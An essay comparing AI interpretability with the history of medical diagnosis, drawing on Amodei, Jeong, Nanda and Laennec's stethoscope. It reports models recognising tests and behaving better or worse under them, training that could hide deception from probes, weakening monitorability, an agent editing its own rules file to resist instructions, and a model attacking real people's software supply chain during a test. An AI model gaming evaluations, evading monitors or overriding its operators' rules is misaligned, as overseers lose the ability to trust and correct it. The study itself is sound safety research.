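He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models with features from a sparse autoencoder. They found the features that were most active when the model refused one harmful request, then strengthened them on other requests. This made the models more likely to refuse, which the team measured by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The experiment shows that strengthening these features can cause refusals, or at least the phrases used to detect them. It does not show that the features cause the model's ordinary refusals, because strengthening them enough might produce the same words through a different mechanism. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the features and see whether the ordinary refusals stopped.

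## The case for examining AI models as doctors examine bodies

Some researchers want to use these tools as doctors use scans, to find out what is wrong with a model, choose a treatment, and check whether it worked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) and called the goal an "MRI for AI".

Amodei imagines a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including a tendency to lie or seek power and weak points that let users get around its safeguards. The developer would then train the model to correct these problems and scan it again, as a doctor might order a second MRI to see how a treatment is going. Amodei expects companies to make such check-ups part of testing their most capable models before release. A model could fail a check-up without having done anything wrong, much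 as Duffin says a patient can be ill without feeling ill.

He did not think the tools were ready. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the team had found at most about 3% of them. He also wrote that a complete list of concepts would not by itself make anyone safer, though teams at Anthropic had already used interpretability tools to help find a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

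### When the outputs look fine

Amodei's main argument concerns deception. Because developers do not design what a model learns, training could produce a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. A tester who looks for this tendency in the model's answers must rely on answers that may themselves be deceptive. Amodei compares this method to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is "very obviously unreliable". Evidence from inside the model would be more independent, as long as developers do not also train the model to produce readings that look good.

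In 2025, deception and power-seeking by AI models were mostly a worry about the future. Amodei knew of experiments in which somewhat artificial training had led models to deceive, but of no solid evidence that either behavior had arisen in ordinary use. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have since carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

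Outputs can also mislead a tester when the model has no plan to deceive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. A tester who only counted misaligned answers would have reported a perfect score, but the model had been recognising that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team used steering to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so lost recognition may not explain the whole rise.

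A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases when they used their written descriptions of activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and they supported the findings with other methods. Their audit is a small working example of Amodei's check-up. Lindsey expects such check-ups to become more necessary because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

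In the essay *Neural networks and the human body*, Thomas Dooms objects more broadly to studying only the surface of AI models. One example is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model fail. Dooms grants that this work has helped protect models, but notes that attackers can often get past a defence with a slightly different technique because nobody understands why the weakness exists. Dooms concludes that judging such a complex system from its surface will "inevitably lead to false conclusions".

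"Inevitably" is too strong, even by Dooms's own evidence. The essay describes a model that recognised horses by a date printed at the bottom of nearly every horse photograph. Researchers found this with heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that a model relies on. But Dooms adds that the model's outputs had also revealed this reliance on the date, because the model was unusually confident about horses.

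Dooms, who admits to knowing nothing about medicine, compares surface-level research to the ancient theory of four humours, which blamed illness on an imbalance of blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile. But the humours were a theory about the inside of the body, and Cullen and other nosologists kept to symptoms to avoid such theories. The example better supports another of Dooms's complaints, that interpretability researchers accept explanations because they seem reasonable. Dooms also admits to judging many graphs in papers by whether they look "about right".

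### The goal for 2027

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

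Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes how the team's research changed over the previous year. The team had mainly been trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations. This suggests that the goal of detecting most problems was still some distance off as 2027 approached.

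Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had announced a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Both teams still look inside models. Laennec could use crackles to detect pneumonia without fully understanding how lungs work, and a monitor might likewise detect a fault in a network that nobody fully understands. But Amodei's broad check-up probably requires more of that understanding than a monitor for one known problem does.

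### Medicine as a plan for research

In *Model Medicine* (2026), Jihoon Jeong takes the comparison much further. Jeong, a physician and researcher at the Daegu Gyeongbuk Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, proposes a discipline with 15 branches, including model anatomy, model genetics and model epidemiology. Interpretability would be the anatomy and physiology, and methods of correcting a model would be treatments.

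Jeong insists that the likeness between medicine and AI engineering is structural, not a figure of speech, because doctors and engineers both look after a complex system whose internal state they cannot perceive directly. Doctors observe the patient, run tests, compare the results with known conditions, treat the patient and follow up. An engineer whose model gives false answers has to do much the same. Jeong does not claim that models are alive or conscious, so the fact that they are not made of cells does not weaken the argument.

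A physician in 1800 was in this position too. Cullen followed most of these steps, often by post, but could seldom tell what was wrong inside his patients. Following the same steps as medicine therefore does not guarantee medicine's results. Nor are the steps unique to medicine, since a car mechanic also follows them. Jeong replies, in effect, that medicine has the most mature version of the procedure. That is a good reason to borrow from medicine, but it does not show that the borrowed parts will work.

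Jeong places current research somewhere between Andreas Vesalius, who founded scientific anatomy with a book of 1543, and Rudolf Virchow, who in 1858 explained disease by changes in cells. Researchers can see structures inside a model but cannot yet distinguish one condition from another. William Osler, who systematised clinical methods in the late nineteenth century, represents the stage still to come. This sequence omits the period when Morgagni, Laennec and the Paris hospitals connected anatomy with living patients, which is the part most relevant to a new diagnostic instrument.

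Jeong gives a good example of why scanning a model's weights is not enough. An AI agent on a platform called OpenClaw had permission to edit the file that set out its personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times. The human operator made two of the changes and the agent made the other 12, which included deleting the phrase "eager to please" and giving itself the right to push back against instructions. The agent's weights never changed, so a scan of them would not have detected these edits. Jeong therefore wants examiners to study a model's instructions, surroundings and history as well, much as Laennec warned doctors not to attend only to local lesions.

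### Neural MRI

Jeong's working instrument is Neural MRI, a free program that combines existing interpretability methods. It has five scan types, named after kinds of brain scan:

| Scan | What it examines in a model |
|---|---|
| T1 | The design: number of layers, their parts and their sizes |
| T2 | Statistics of the weights, such as parts where they barely vary |
| fMRI | Activations while the model processes a prompt |
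| DTI | Routes that information takes to the output |
| FLAIR | Anomalies, such as neighbouring layers with nearly identical results |

The first two scans need no prompt. The DTI scan traces routes by corrupting activations at one point after another and measuring how much the output changes, so it is a series of interventions. Jeong compares these to a contrast agent because they don't change the weights. The program's report follows a radiologist's format, with findings, an impression and a recommendation.

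Jeong reports four cases, using small open models from three companies, with "The capital of France is" as the standard prompt. The first case was meant to show what a healthy model looks like. Google's Gemma-2-2B had no critical anomalies, and only 9% of its components lay on the main routes to the output. The anomaly scan gave raised scores, but they were even across the layers, which Jeong took as consistent with a well-trained model. Nothing independent of the scan showed that Gemma was healthy. Its most likely next word was "a" rather than "Paris", which is a reasonable way to continue the sentence but an odd baseline for a test of factual recall.

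In the second case, Jeong compared Gemma with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on recall, reasoning and creative writing tasks. Gemma's activity was spread across its layers, Llama's was concentrated in the blocks of units in its first two layers, and Qwen relied most on an attention component. Either Gemma or Llama looks abnormal when the other is the standard, with Llama seeming diseased and Gemma wasteful. Jeong concludes that comparing a model with itself, or with others in its family, is better than comparing it with a universal standard.

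In the third case, Jeong put this into practice on Gemma by zeroing, doubling or averaging the activations of ten components, one at a time. None of the 30 changes altered the predicted word. *Model Medicine* infers that no single component is a point of failure, but Jeong tested only ten of Gemma's 52 components (an attention part and a block of units in each of 26 layers). Another test, which swapped France for Poland, suggested that knowledge about particular countries was mostly in later layers.

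The fourth case is the most ambitious because Jeong claims that a scan can predict how a model will respond to treatment. The treatment was instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests. Jeong compared each model with its tuned version and counted how often a disturbance changed the predicted word.

| Model | Prediction before tuning | Changed by disturbance | Prediction after tuning | Changed by disturbance |
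|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "a" (20.7%) | 0 of 30 | "Paris" (20.2%) | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | "Paris" (24.4%) | 4 of 24 | "Paris" (69.8%) | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen | "Paris" (45.1%) | 3 of 24 | "Paris" (51.1%) | 3 of 24 |

Jeong attributes the pattern to differences between the models before tuning. Gemma lacked a mechanism for recalling the answer, so tuning had to build a new, fragile one. Llama had a weak mechanism that tuning strengthened, and Qwen had a strong one that tuning barely affected.

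This may be right, but the outputs alone would have put the three models in the same order. Before tuning, Gemma's top prediction was not "Paris", Llama gave "Paris" a modest probability and Qwen gave it a higher one. Jeong also found the rule in the same three models offered as evidence for it. Laennec predicted the splash in new patients before anyone shook them. A comparable test would be to scan several new models and write down what tuning should do to each before tuning them.

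The scans did better at locating weak points. Both before and after tuning, Llama failed badly when Jeong removed the block of units in its first layer, and Qwen failed badly when Jeong removed the attention part of its first layer. In each model, the same kind of component had dominated the earlier scans. An examiner could not have found these weak points from ordinary outputs. However, the DTI scan already measures how much the output suffers when a component is damaged, so it was bound to agree with the later test to some extent.

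Jeong acknowledges that the program cannot diagnose a model and that no one has established normal ranges for its readings. Of five planned layers of diagnosis, only the internal scan works. Jeong has designed the second, a profile of a model's behaviour, but has not validated it at scale. The other three are only concepts. They would cover a model's surroundings, the links between those surroundings and its internals, and change over time. The scheme for classifying disorders has had little testing, and Jeong calls the plan for treatment "entirely theoretical".

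### The argument beside Duffin's

Amodei, Jeong and Dooms together make an argument with steps much like Duffin's, though they do not cite her. There is little evidence for some of the steps.

| Duffin on medicine | The same step for AI | Support from these authors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors defined diseases by symptoms | Developers define faults by outputs | Good: names such as "hallucination" describe what a model produces |
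| Pathologists had already described many lesions | Researchers know which internal states go with which faults | Mostly assumed |
| The stethoscope revealed lesions in living patients | Tools reveal the causes of faults in working models | Partial: a few audits, mostly of known concerns |
| A lesion could serve as the diagnosis | An internal cause can serve as the diagnosis and guide repair | Assumed for repair |
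| Doctors extended the idea from the lungs to other diseases | Success with some faults will extend to most | Assumed |

The second step matters most for the instrument Amodei chose, the MRI. A radiologist can interpret a shadow on a scan because other doctors have compared many similar shadows with diseased tissue. Amodei describes the scanner but says much less about where the equivalent knowledge for AI models would come from. Jeong recognizes this gap and writes that without a definition of normal, "every observation is equally remarkable and none is diagnostic".

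Amodei also relies more on the fourth step than Duffin does, because his cycle of scanning, treating and scanning again fails if developers cannot act on what they find. Her argument does not depend on a cure. If the last step means that every fault has a cause in the weights, Jeong's own example of the self-edited file contradicts it.

The argument about deception has no counterpart in Duffin's account. Patients could mislead Laennec about their symptoms, but a cavity in the lung would not disappear because he was examining it. If a model can behave differently when examined, developers have a reason to look inside it that doctors never had. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 support the idea that a model's outputs can change in this way. Amodei still has to assume that the activations will remain informative when the outputs are not.

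## The case that neural networks are too unlike bodies

Amodei, Jeong and Dooms all rely on one similarity between bodies and neural networks, which is that outward behaviour does not fully reveal what happens inside. But the two also differ greatly. Researchers can read every number in a network, two networks need not have any organs in common, developers can discard a faulty model, and a model may change in response to being examined. Each difference gives critics an objection to the medical comparison, though some objections are better than others.

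### Nothing is hidden

Laennec could not see a patient's lungs until the patient was dead. In Duffin's account, the stethoscope mattered because it let doctors find lesions in the living. AI researchers never had this problem, so if the stethoscope's achievement was access, they don't need an equivalent. They can stop a network halfway through a sentence, save its activations, copy it, cut a component out of the copy, and run both versions from the same point. This leaves the original unharmed, whereas a doctor can't perform an autopsy and then go on treating the patient.

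Researchers lack an understanding of the numbers in a neural network, and complete access to them does not guarantee one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, but Jonas and Kording studied it as if nobody did, using standard neuroscience methods.

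Jonas and Kording studied 3,510 of the chip's transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Another team had dissolved the packaging in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out every connection, so that a computer could simulate the chip accurately. Jonas and Kording ran three old video games on the simulation, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as an animal's behaviours. They could record every switch at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

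They also knew what a good explanation would look like. An engineering student would say that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses a special unit to do arithmetic on numbers held in small stores called registers. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods produced this explanation.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

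| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong, though someone who did not know the chip might conclude from the experiment that it does. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. The experiment shows only that one game could not start without a particular transistor, while the other two could.

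Other methods were misleading in different ways. The switching of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its calculations. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections but missed an obvious one.

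One of their methods resembles a sparse autoencoder. They described the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. These matches were correct but didn't explain much about how the chip processes information.

Interpretability researchers use methods much like these when they remove components, name features by what activates them, or split activations into parts. Jeong's test of Gemma, which disturbed ten components and watched a single predicted word, looks much like the transistor experiment. Jonas and Kording mention neural networks only briefly, as another system that people built but still mostly don't understand.

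Their result is less damaging than it first appears, because they tested what they call a naive use of the methods, on three games that had done little more than start up. They say they could have isolated one operation if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and could have looked for an adder if they had known that chips contain them. Interpretability researchers do have this control over the input, and activation patching depends on it. They sometimes have the theory as well. Researchers could make sense of the small network that learned clock arithmetic partly because mathematicians already knew about Fourier transforms.

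The history of the stethoscope also offers an answer to the access objection. Anyone could put an ear to a chest before 1816, and the Hippocratic writers knew the splash that Laennec heard in Potu. Laennec's larger contribution was to work out what the sounds meant by comparing what he heard in patients with what their autopsies showed. The objection therefore counts against the comparison with his instrument, but not the comparison with his method. It also gives reason to doubt that a better scanner would be enough, an expectation that Amodei's talk of an MRI can encourage.

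The chip study is almost encouraging for a narrower purpose. The pattern that Jonas and Kording found might have satisfied someone who only wanted to know when the chip was writing to memory. Similarly, a monitor for one known fault in an AI model needs only a pattern that continues to match that fault.

### No common anatomy

A doctor who has examined a hundred chests knows roughly where to find the heart in the next one. Laennec knew where the liver lies, so he could warn that dullness low on the right side was ambiguous. He could also learn what healthy breathing sounds like before he listened for disease.

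Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Their weights start out roughly random, so two networks trained on the same text might do the same job with different units. In Jeong's comparison, activity was spread across Gemma's layers but concentrated in Llama's first two, and neither pattern was a fault. Doctors can call a heart enlarged because they know how big hearts usually are, but Jeong had no similar baseline for how activity is spread across layers.

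It is not obvious what should count as an organ in a neural network, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Amodei explains that models apparently store more concepts than they have units by representing each concept as a combination of units, which researchers call superposition. Features are their attempt to recover the real parts from this mixture, so the objection depends largely on whether the same features appear in another network or when someone repeats the analysis on the same one.

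There is some reason to expect different networks to share features. Amodei describes work on image models between 2014 and 2020 that found units for cars and for wheels, and showed that the car unit responds to wheels in the lower part of the car. Some units resembled neurons that neuroscientists had reported in people, such as one said to respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Researchers have since extracted features from language models of all sizes. But these examples are the ones people found easy to recognise, so they do not show what proportion of its features one network shares with another.

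A researcher can measure this for repeated runs on one network. Suppose someone trains a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, starting from different random weights. Each run produces a list of directions. To find out whether direction *d* from one run reappears in the other, the researcher compares it with every direction *e* on the other list:

similarity = *d*·*e* / (‖*d*‖ ‖*e*‖)

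A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, so most people would call them the same feature. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, which is harder to judge. Directions from two different networks can't be compared this way, because the numbers in their activations stand for different things. Researchers can instead check whether the two features are active on the same passages of text.

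Two earlier results give some reason to doubt that networks have a stable anatomy. He and colleagues found that a larger set of features gave less stable results than a smaller one in parts of the Qwen3 models. Goodfire saw hints that different substitute networks might break the same calculation into different steps. Neither result proves that networks lack a stable anatomy, because the tools may be at fault. An anatomist who found different organs each time they dissected the same body would suspect their method of dissection.

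Human anatomy is also less tidy than the objection assumes. Jonas and Kording note that even specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas. A better reply is that developers may not need an anatomy that all models share. A company can serve all its customers from identical copies of one set of weights, whereas no two patients, even twins, are that similar. What researchers learn about one copy's weights holds for every copy until the company changes them, although the instructions and surroundings may differ. The probes that Google and Anthropic use on their own models need only this consistency between copies.

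Researchers may have to start again with each new model, perhaps every few months, whereas the lungs Laennec described were the same kind that doctors would examine for centuries. Jeong's proposal to compare a model with itself, or with others in its family, provides a rough norm, but it will miss any fault that the whole family shares. The objection therefore matters little for a monitor built for one model, but it considerably weakens Jeong's larger plan for a general medicine of models.

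### Doctors cannot build their patients

Doctors have to work with the patients they get, but a developer can retrain a faulty model, restrict what it does, or decide not to release it, possibly without knowing what is wrong inside. So even if interpretability works, it might not be the best use of researchers' time. Some critics also doubt that a full internal explanation is possible.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its detailed internal workings. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of this effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and they blame a mistaken assumption at the foundation of the field. Writing the month after Amodei's essay appeared, they contrast his optimism with Google DeepMind's decision that March to give sparse autoencoders a lower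 priority.

There is now good evidence that looking inside a model can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, written descriptions of its activations led Anthropic's researchers to the mistranslated training examples. But the descriptions cover only what the activations seem to contain, not the calculation that produced them, so the case is weak evidence that anyone will fully explain a model.

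Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has moved some way towards the critics on whether neural networks can be fully explained. Since mid-2024, he has been more pessimistic about the ambitious version of the field and more optimistic about practical uses, according to the MATS profile *Neel Nanda*. MATS trains AI safety researchers, many of whom he has supervised.

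In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team advises researchers to start with a problem that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, something they can measure today that stands in for the real aim. They should then try the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or steering, and invent something more complicated only if these fail. The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven work, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on it and check the results on a proxy task.

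Two of those simple methods, prompting and reading the written reasoning, use only what the model produces. Nanda's team would therefore often start with the same methods as a behavioural tester, and look inside the model if those were not enough. This is closer to Laennec's practice than a brain scan is, since he combined questions and percussion with what he heard through the stethoscope.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that interpretability researchers are also useful because they know how to work with a model's internals, even when the work explains nothing. His example is steering a model so that it does not think it is being tested.

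Researchers can give more weight to behaviour without accepting it at face value. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and found that it was "just really confused". A developer who classified models only by their behaviour might have grouped this one with a model that deliberately resisted shutdown, much as Cullen's definition of dyspnoea covered patients with quite different lung conditions. But researchers may sometimes be able to tell the two models apart with a few well-chosen changes to the prompt, without examining activations.

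Another alternative is to build systems that people understand from the start. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) proposed taking this seriously. In a commenter's summary of the analogy, it is easier to repair a broken car with working parts than to make a working elephant into something safe to drive. If people can take a powerful network apart into pieces they understand, perhaps they could assemble a system from such pieces instead. If they can't, interpretability faces serious difficulty anyway. Krueger corrected the commenter, claiming only that building from scratch "may be better".

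Several readers disputed the analogy. John Wentworth replied that nobody has a broken car to repair, because nobody knows the principles needed to build an engine, and that researchers study the elephant to learn those principles. Nanda thought people might recognise the pieces of a trained network but be unable to work out how to assemble them. That seems plausible, since following a proof is usually easier than finding one. Krueger answered that nobody has shown which is easier here, because researchers must first extract the pieces from the network.

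A more useful disagreement was about how much of a model researchers need to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, who was working with model internals at Redwood Research, argued that they can get some evidence of lying without explaining how the model chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger thought they would probably have to explain such things to be sure that a model was lying. Probes that detect cyberattack requests partly support Greenblatt, because they work without any theory of the model's grammar. Lying is harder to detect, because researchers have to distinguish an intention to deceive from ignorance or confusion, which can also produce false answers.

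The history of medicine offers little help with Krueger's proposal, because doctors never had the option of designing a healthier species. For engineers, designing a different kind of AI system remains a serious possibility. But developers currently train their most capable models instead of assembling them from understood parts, and people already use those models, so someone still has to examine them.

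### When the examination changes the result

Training could change a neural network so that it looks healthy when inspected, even if nobody intends this. Nothing like this happens to a patient examined with a stethoscope. Listening to a lung does not alter a cavity in it, and although a nervous patient's heart may beat faster, it does not change its structure over months to sound healthy.

Suppose a probe gives high scores when a model is being deceptive, and developers train the model to produce lower scores. Training shifts the weights in whatever direction reduces the score, so the model might become less deceptive, or it might represent deception in a form that the probe no longer detects. The score falls in both cases, so developers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

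Amodei therefore argues that interpretability should work like a hidden exam. Developers would train the model by other methods and reserve the internal readings for checking the result. He says they should be very hesitant to train models meant for use directly on those readings, because the readings would then no longer be an independent check. He also says they should avoid consulting the readings too often during one training run and adjusting the training in response, because each consultation passes a little information about the exam into the training, though much more slowly than direct training does.

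A calculation shows why repeated checks matter. Imagine a scan that catches 80% of faulty models. Developers scan a faulty model, retrain it if it fails, and scan it again, but the retraining never removes the fault. If each version has a separate one-in-five chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The developers would probably end up with a faulty model that had passed the scan, even though nobody had trained on the readings directly. The figure is only an illustration, because real versions of one model would not be independent.

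Amodei gives this warning in a footnote to his comparison with a doctor's repeated MRI scans. His rule limits how often a developer can repeat the cycle, while a doctor can repeat it with much less worry.

Medicine has a milder form of the problem. Laennec hoped to judge the effect of bloodletting by how the heart sounds changed. A doctor who kept bleeding patients until their hearts sounded better would have been treating the sound and perhaps harming the patients. Doctors usually guard against this by checking something other than the sign, such as whether patients live longer. AI developers could likewise keep some tests entirely out of training.

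Nanda disagrees with those who want nobody to work on training with internal readings. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes a common belief among safety researchers that this is "the most forbidden technique", and mentions recent criticism of Goodfire for investing in it. Nanda does not know whether using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it could plausibly help a great deal and that not finding out would be a clear mistake. His position conflicts less with Amodei's rule than it seems to, since Amodei was writing about models that companies intend to use. Researchers can study the technique on other models and measure how far the readings deteriorate.

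A model can also respond to an examination without any change to its weights, by recognising that it is being tested. This has become common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made.

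| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before release. Its results indicate that several properties that let monitors catch AI misbehavior are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

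Models other than Claude also show test awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

The effect of the awareness on behaviour is less clear. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell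 from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. Behavior may therefore depend on what the model infers about the test's purpose. That could also explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured.

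A test can thus make a model look worse or better than it is, so developers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested just by marking down every good result. Bad results are easier to use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI test, tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

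Test awareness makes it harder to judge models by their outputs, which is one of the better reasons to look inside them. Patients can understate their symptoms, and Laennec valued chest sounds because they came directly from the organ. Researchers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's activations, and can sometimes weaken it by steering, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this works only if the tools correctly identify what they detect. Anthropic's 43% figure depends on an investigator's interpretation of internal readings, and would be wrong if those readings were wrong.

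## How a reading is shown to be right

Most claims about what happens inside a model depend on someone interpreting its activations correctly. Supporters and critics of the medical comparison agree that researchers can record every activation, but disagree about what would confirm that a signal means what the examiner thinks. Laennec checked his interpretations by autopsy. This worked well for the lungs but badly for the heart, where he sometimes correctly predicted what an autopsy would find but was wrong about why.

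### The second heart sound

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, which receive blood, and two lower ones, the ventricles, which pump it out. Valves between the upper and lower chambers and at the exits keep blood from flowing backwards. Each beat makes two sounds, the first when the valves between the chambers close and the second when the exit valves close.

Laennec thought the heart sounds came from muscle contracting. The first sound coincided with the pulse in the neck and was loudest over the lower tip of the heart, so he attributed it to the ventricles. The second was loudest high on the breastbone, and he attributed it to the atria. Duffin considers these observations accurate and only the explanation wrong. Laennec believed that any contracting muscle makes a noise, and between 1819 and 1822 he tried to test this by listening to the muscles of patients with tetanus.

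Laennec's explanation seemed to conflict with William Harvey, who wrote in 1628 that the atria contract before the ventricles. Duffin suggests that Laennec may have seen no conflict, since in a repeating cycle each contraction comes both before and after the other. An autopsy could show whether an atrium was enlarged, but it could not settle the question because a stopped heart makes no sounds.

### Correct predictions from a wrong explanation

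In some patients Laennec heard a muffled noise along with the second heart sound. Since he thought the atria made the second sound, he took the noise as a sign of an enlarged atrium. The noise comes from blood rushing through a narrowed mitral valve, between the left atrium and the left ventricle. But a narrowed mitral valve also makes the left atrium enlarge, so a pathologist could well have found the enlarged atrium Laennec predicted.

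Laennec's signs of a thickened or stretched heart worked in a similar way. He taught that soft heart sounds meant thick muscle and loud ones meant stretched chambers. Dirichard, a man of 45, entered hospital in August 1818 with a strong heartbeat, a loud first sound and no second sound. The doctors suspected a thickened ventricle, and the autopsy the next February confirmed it, although by Laennec's rule the first sound should have been soft. In 1826 Laennec moved the case to his chapter on the heart and stressed the missing second sound instead, reasoning that the large ventricle had pushed the atria away from the chest wall. Duffin thinks the main artery had probably stretched so wide that its valve no longer closed properly. That would explain the missing sound, and the leak would also have enlarged the ventricle.

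Duffin concludes that loud and soft heart sounds were both sensitive and specific signs, but she supports this with only three cases. In one, no prediction from before the patient's death survives, and in another, the student misread the soft sounds and got the diagnosis wrong. She is still right about the broader point that a sign can predict a lesion even if the examiner is mistaken about what connects them.

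Such a sign works only while the unknown connection lasts. A doctor who relied on the muffled noise would miss an atrium enlarged by something other than a narrowed valve. A probe could fail in the same way if researchers trained it on examples of deception but it actually detected the work of keeping two versions of a story consistent. It might pass every test they have and then miss a model that lies without keeping a second version.

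Laennec also had much less evidence for the heart than for the lungs. Only six of the fifty cases in his 1819 book concerned the heart and great vessels, and he matched what he had heard to an autopsy in only two of them. Another of the heart patients, a young man named Ponsard, was still alive when the book presented him as an example of valve disease, and he appeared again in the 1826 second edition, still without an autopsy. The first edition also referred readers to five cases elsewhere in the book that seemed to contradict Laennec's conclusions about the heart, but he removed those references from the second.

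Even with an autopsy, the examiner could interpret the findings generously to fit the diagnosis. In December 1821, the heart sounds of a 67-year-old man named Moissonet suggested stretched chambers. The pathology report described his heart as "not very large", but added that the cavities were perhaps a little larger than the walls were thick. Duffin calls this verbal "stretching" and found it in several hospital records. By 1824, the notes rarely mentioned heart sounds.

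### Murmurs, egophony and a missed sign

In May 1820, examiners predicted that a 35-year-old woman had a hardened mitral valve because of a murmur and a vibration over her heart, and the autopsy showed that she did. Three years later, Laennec was teaching that murmurs indicated only spasm, because he had found too many of them in people with healthy valves.

Laennec had some evidence that spasm could cause murmurs. His colleague Victor Collin described how a person who rests an elbow on a table, puts the hand over the ear and clenches the jaw hears a noise like a murmur. This suggests that contracting muscle can make such a noise, but not that it causes the murmur in a patient's heart. An autopsy could refute Laennec's earlier reading of a murmur as valve disease, but it could neither confirm nor refute spasm.

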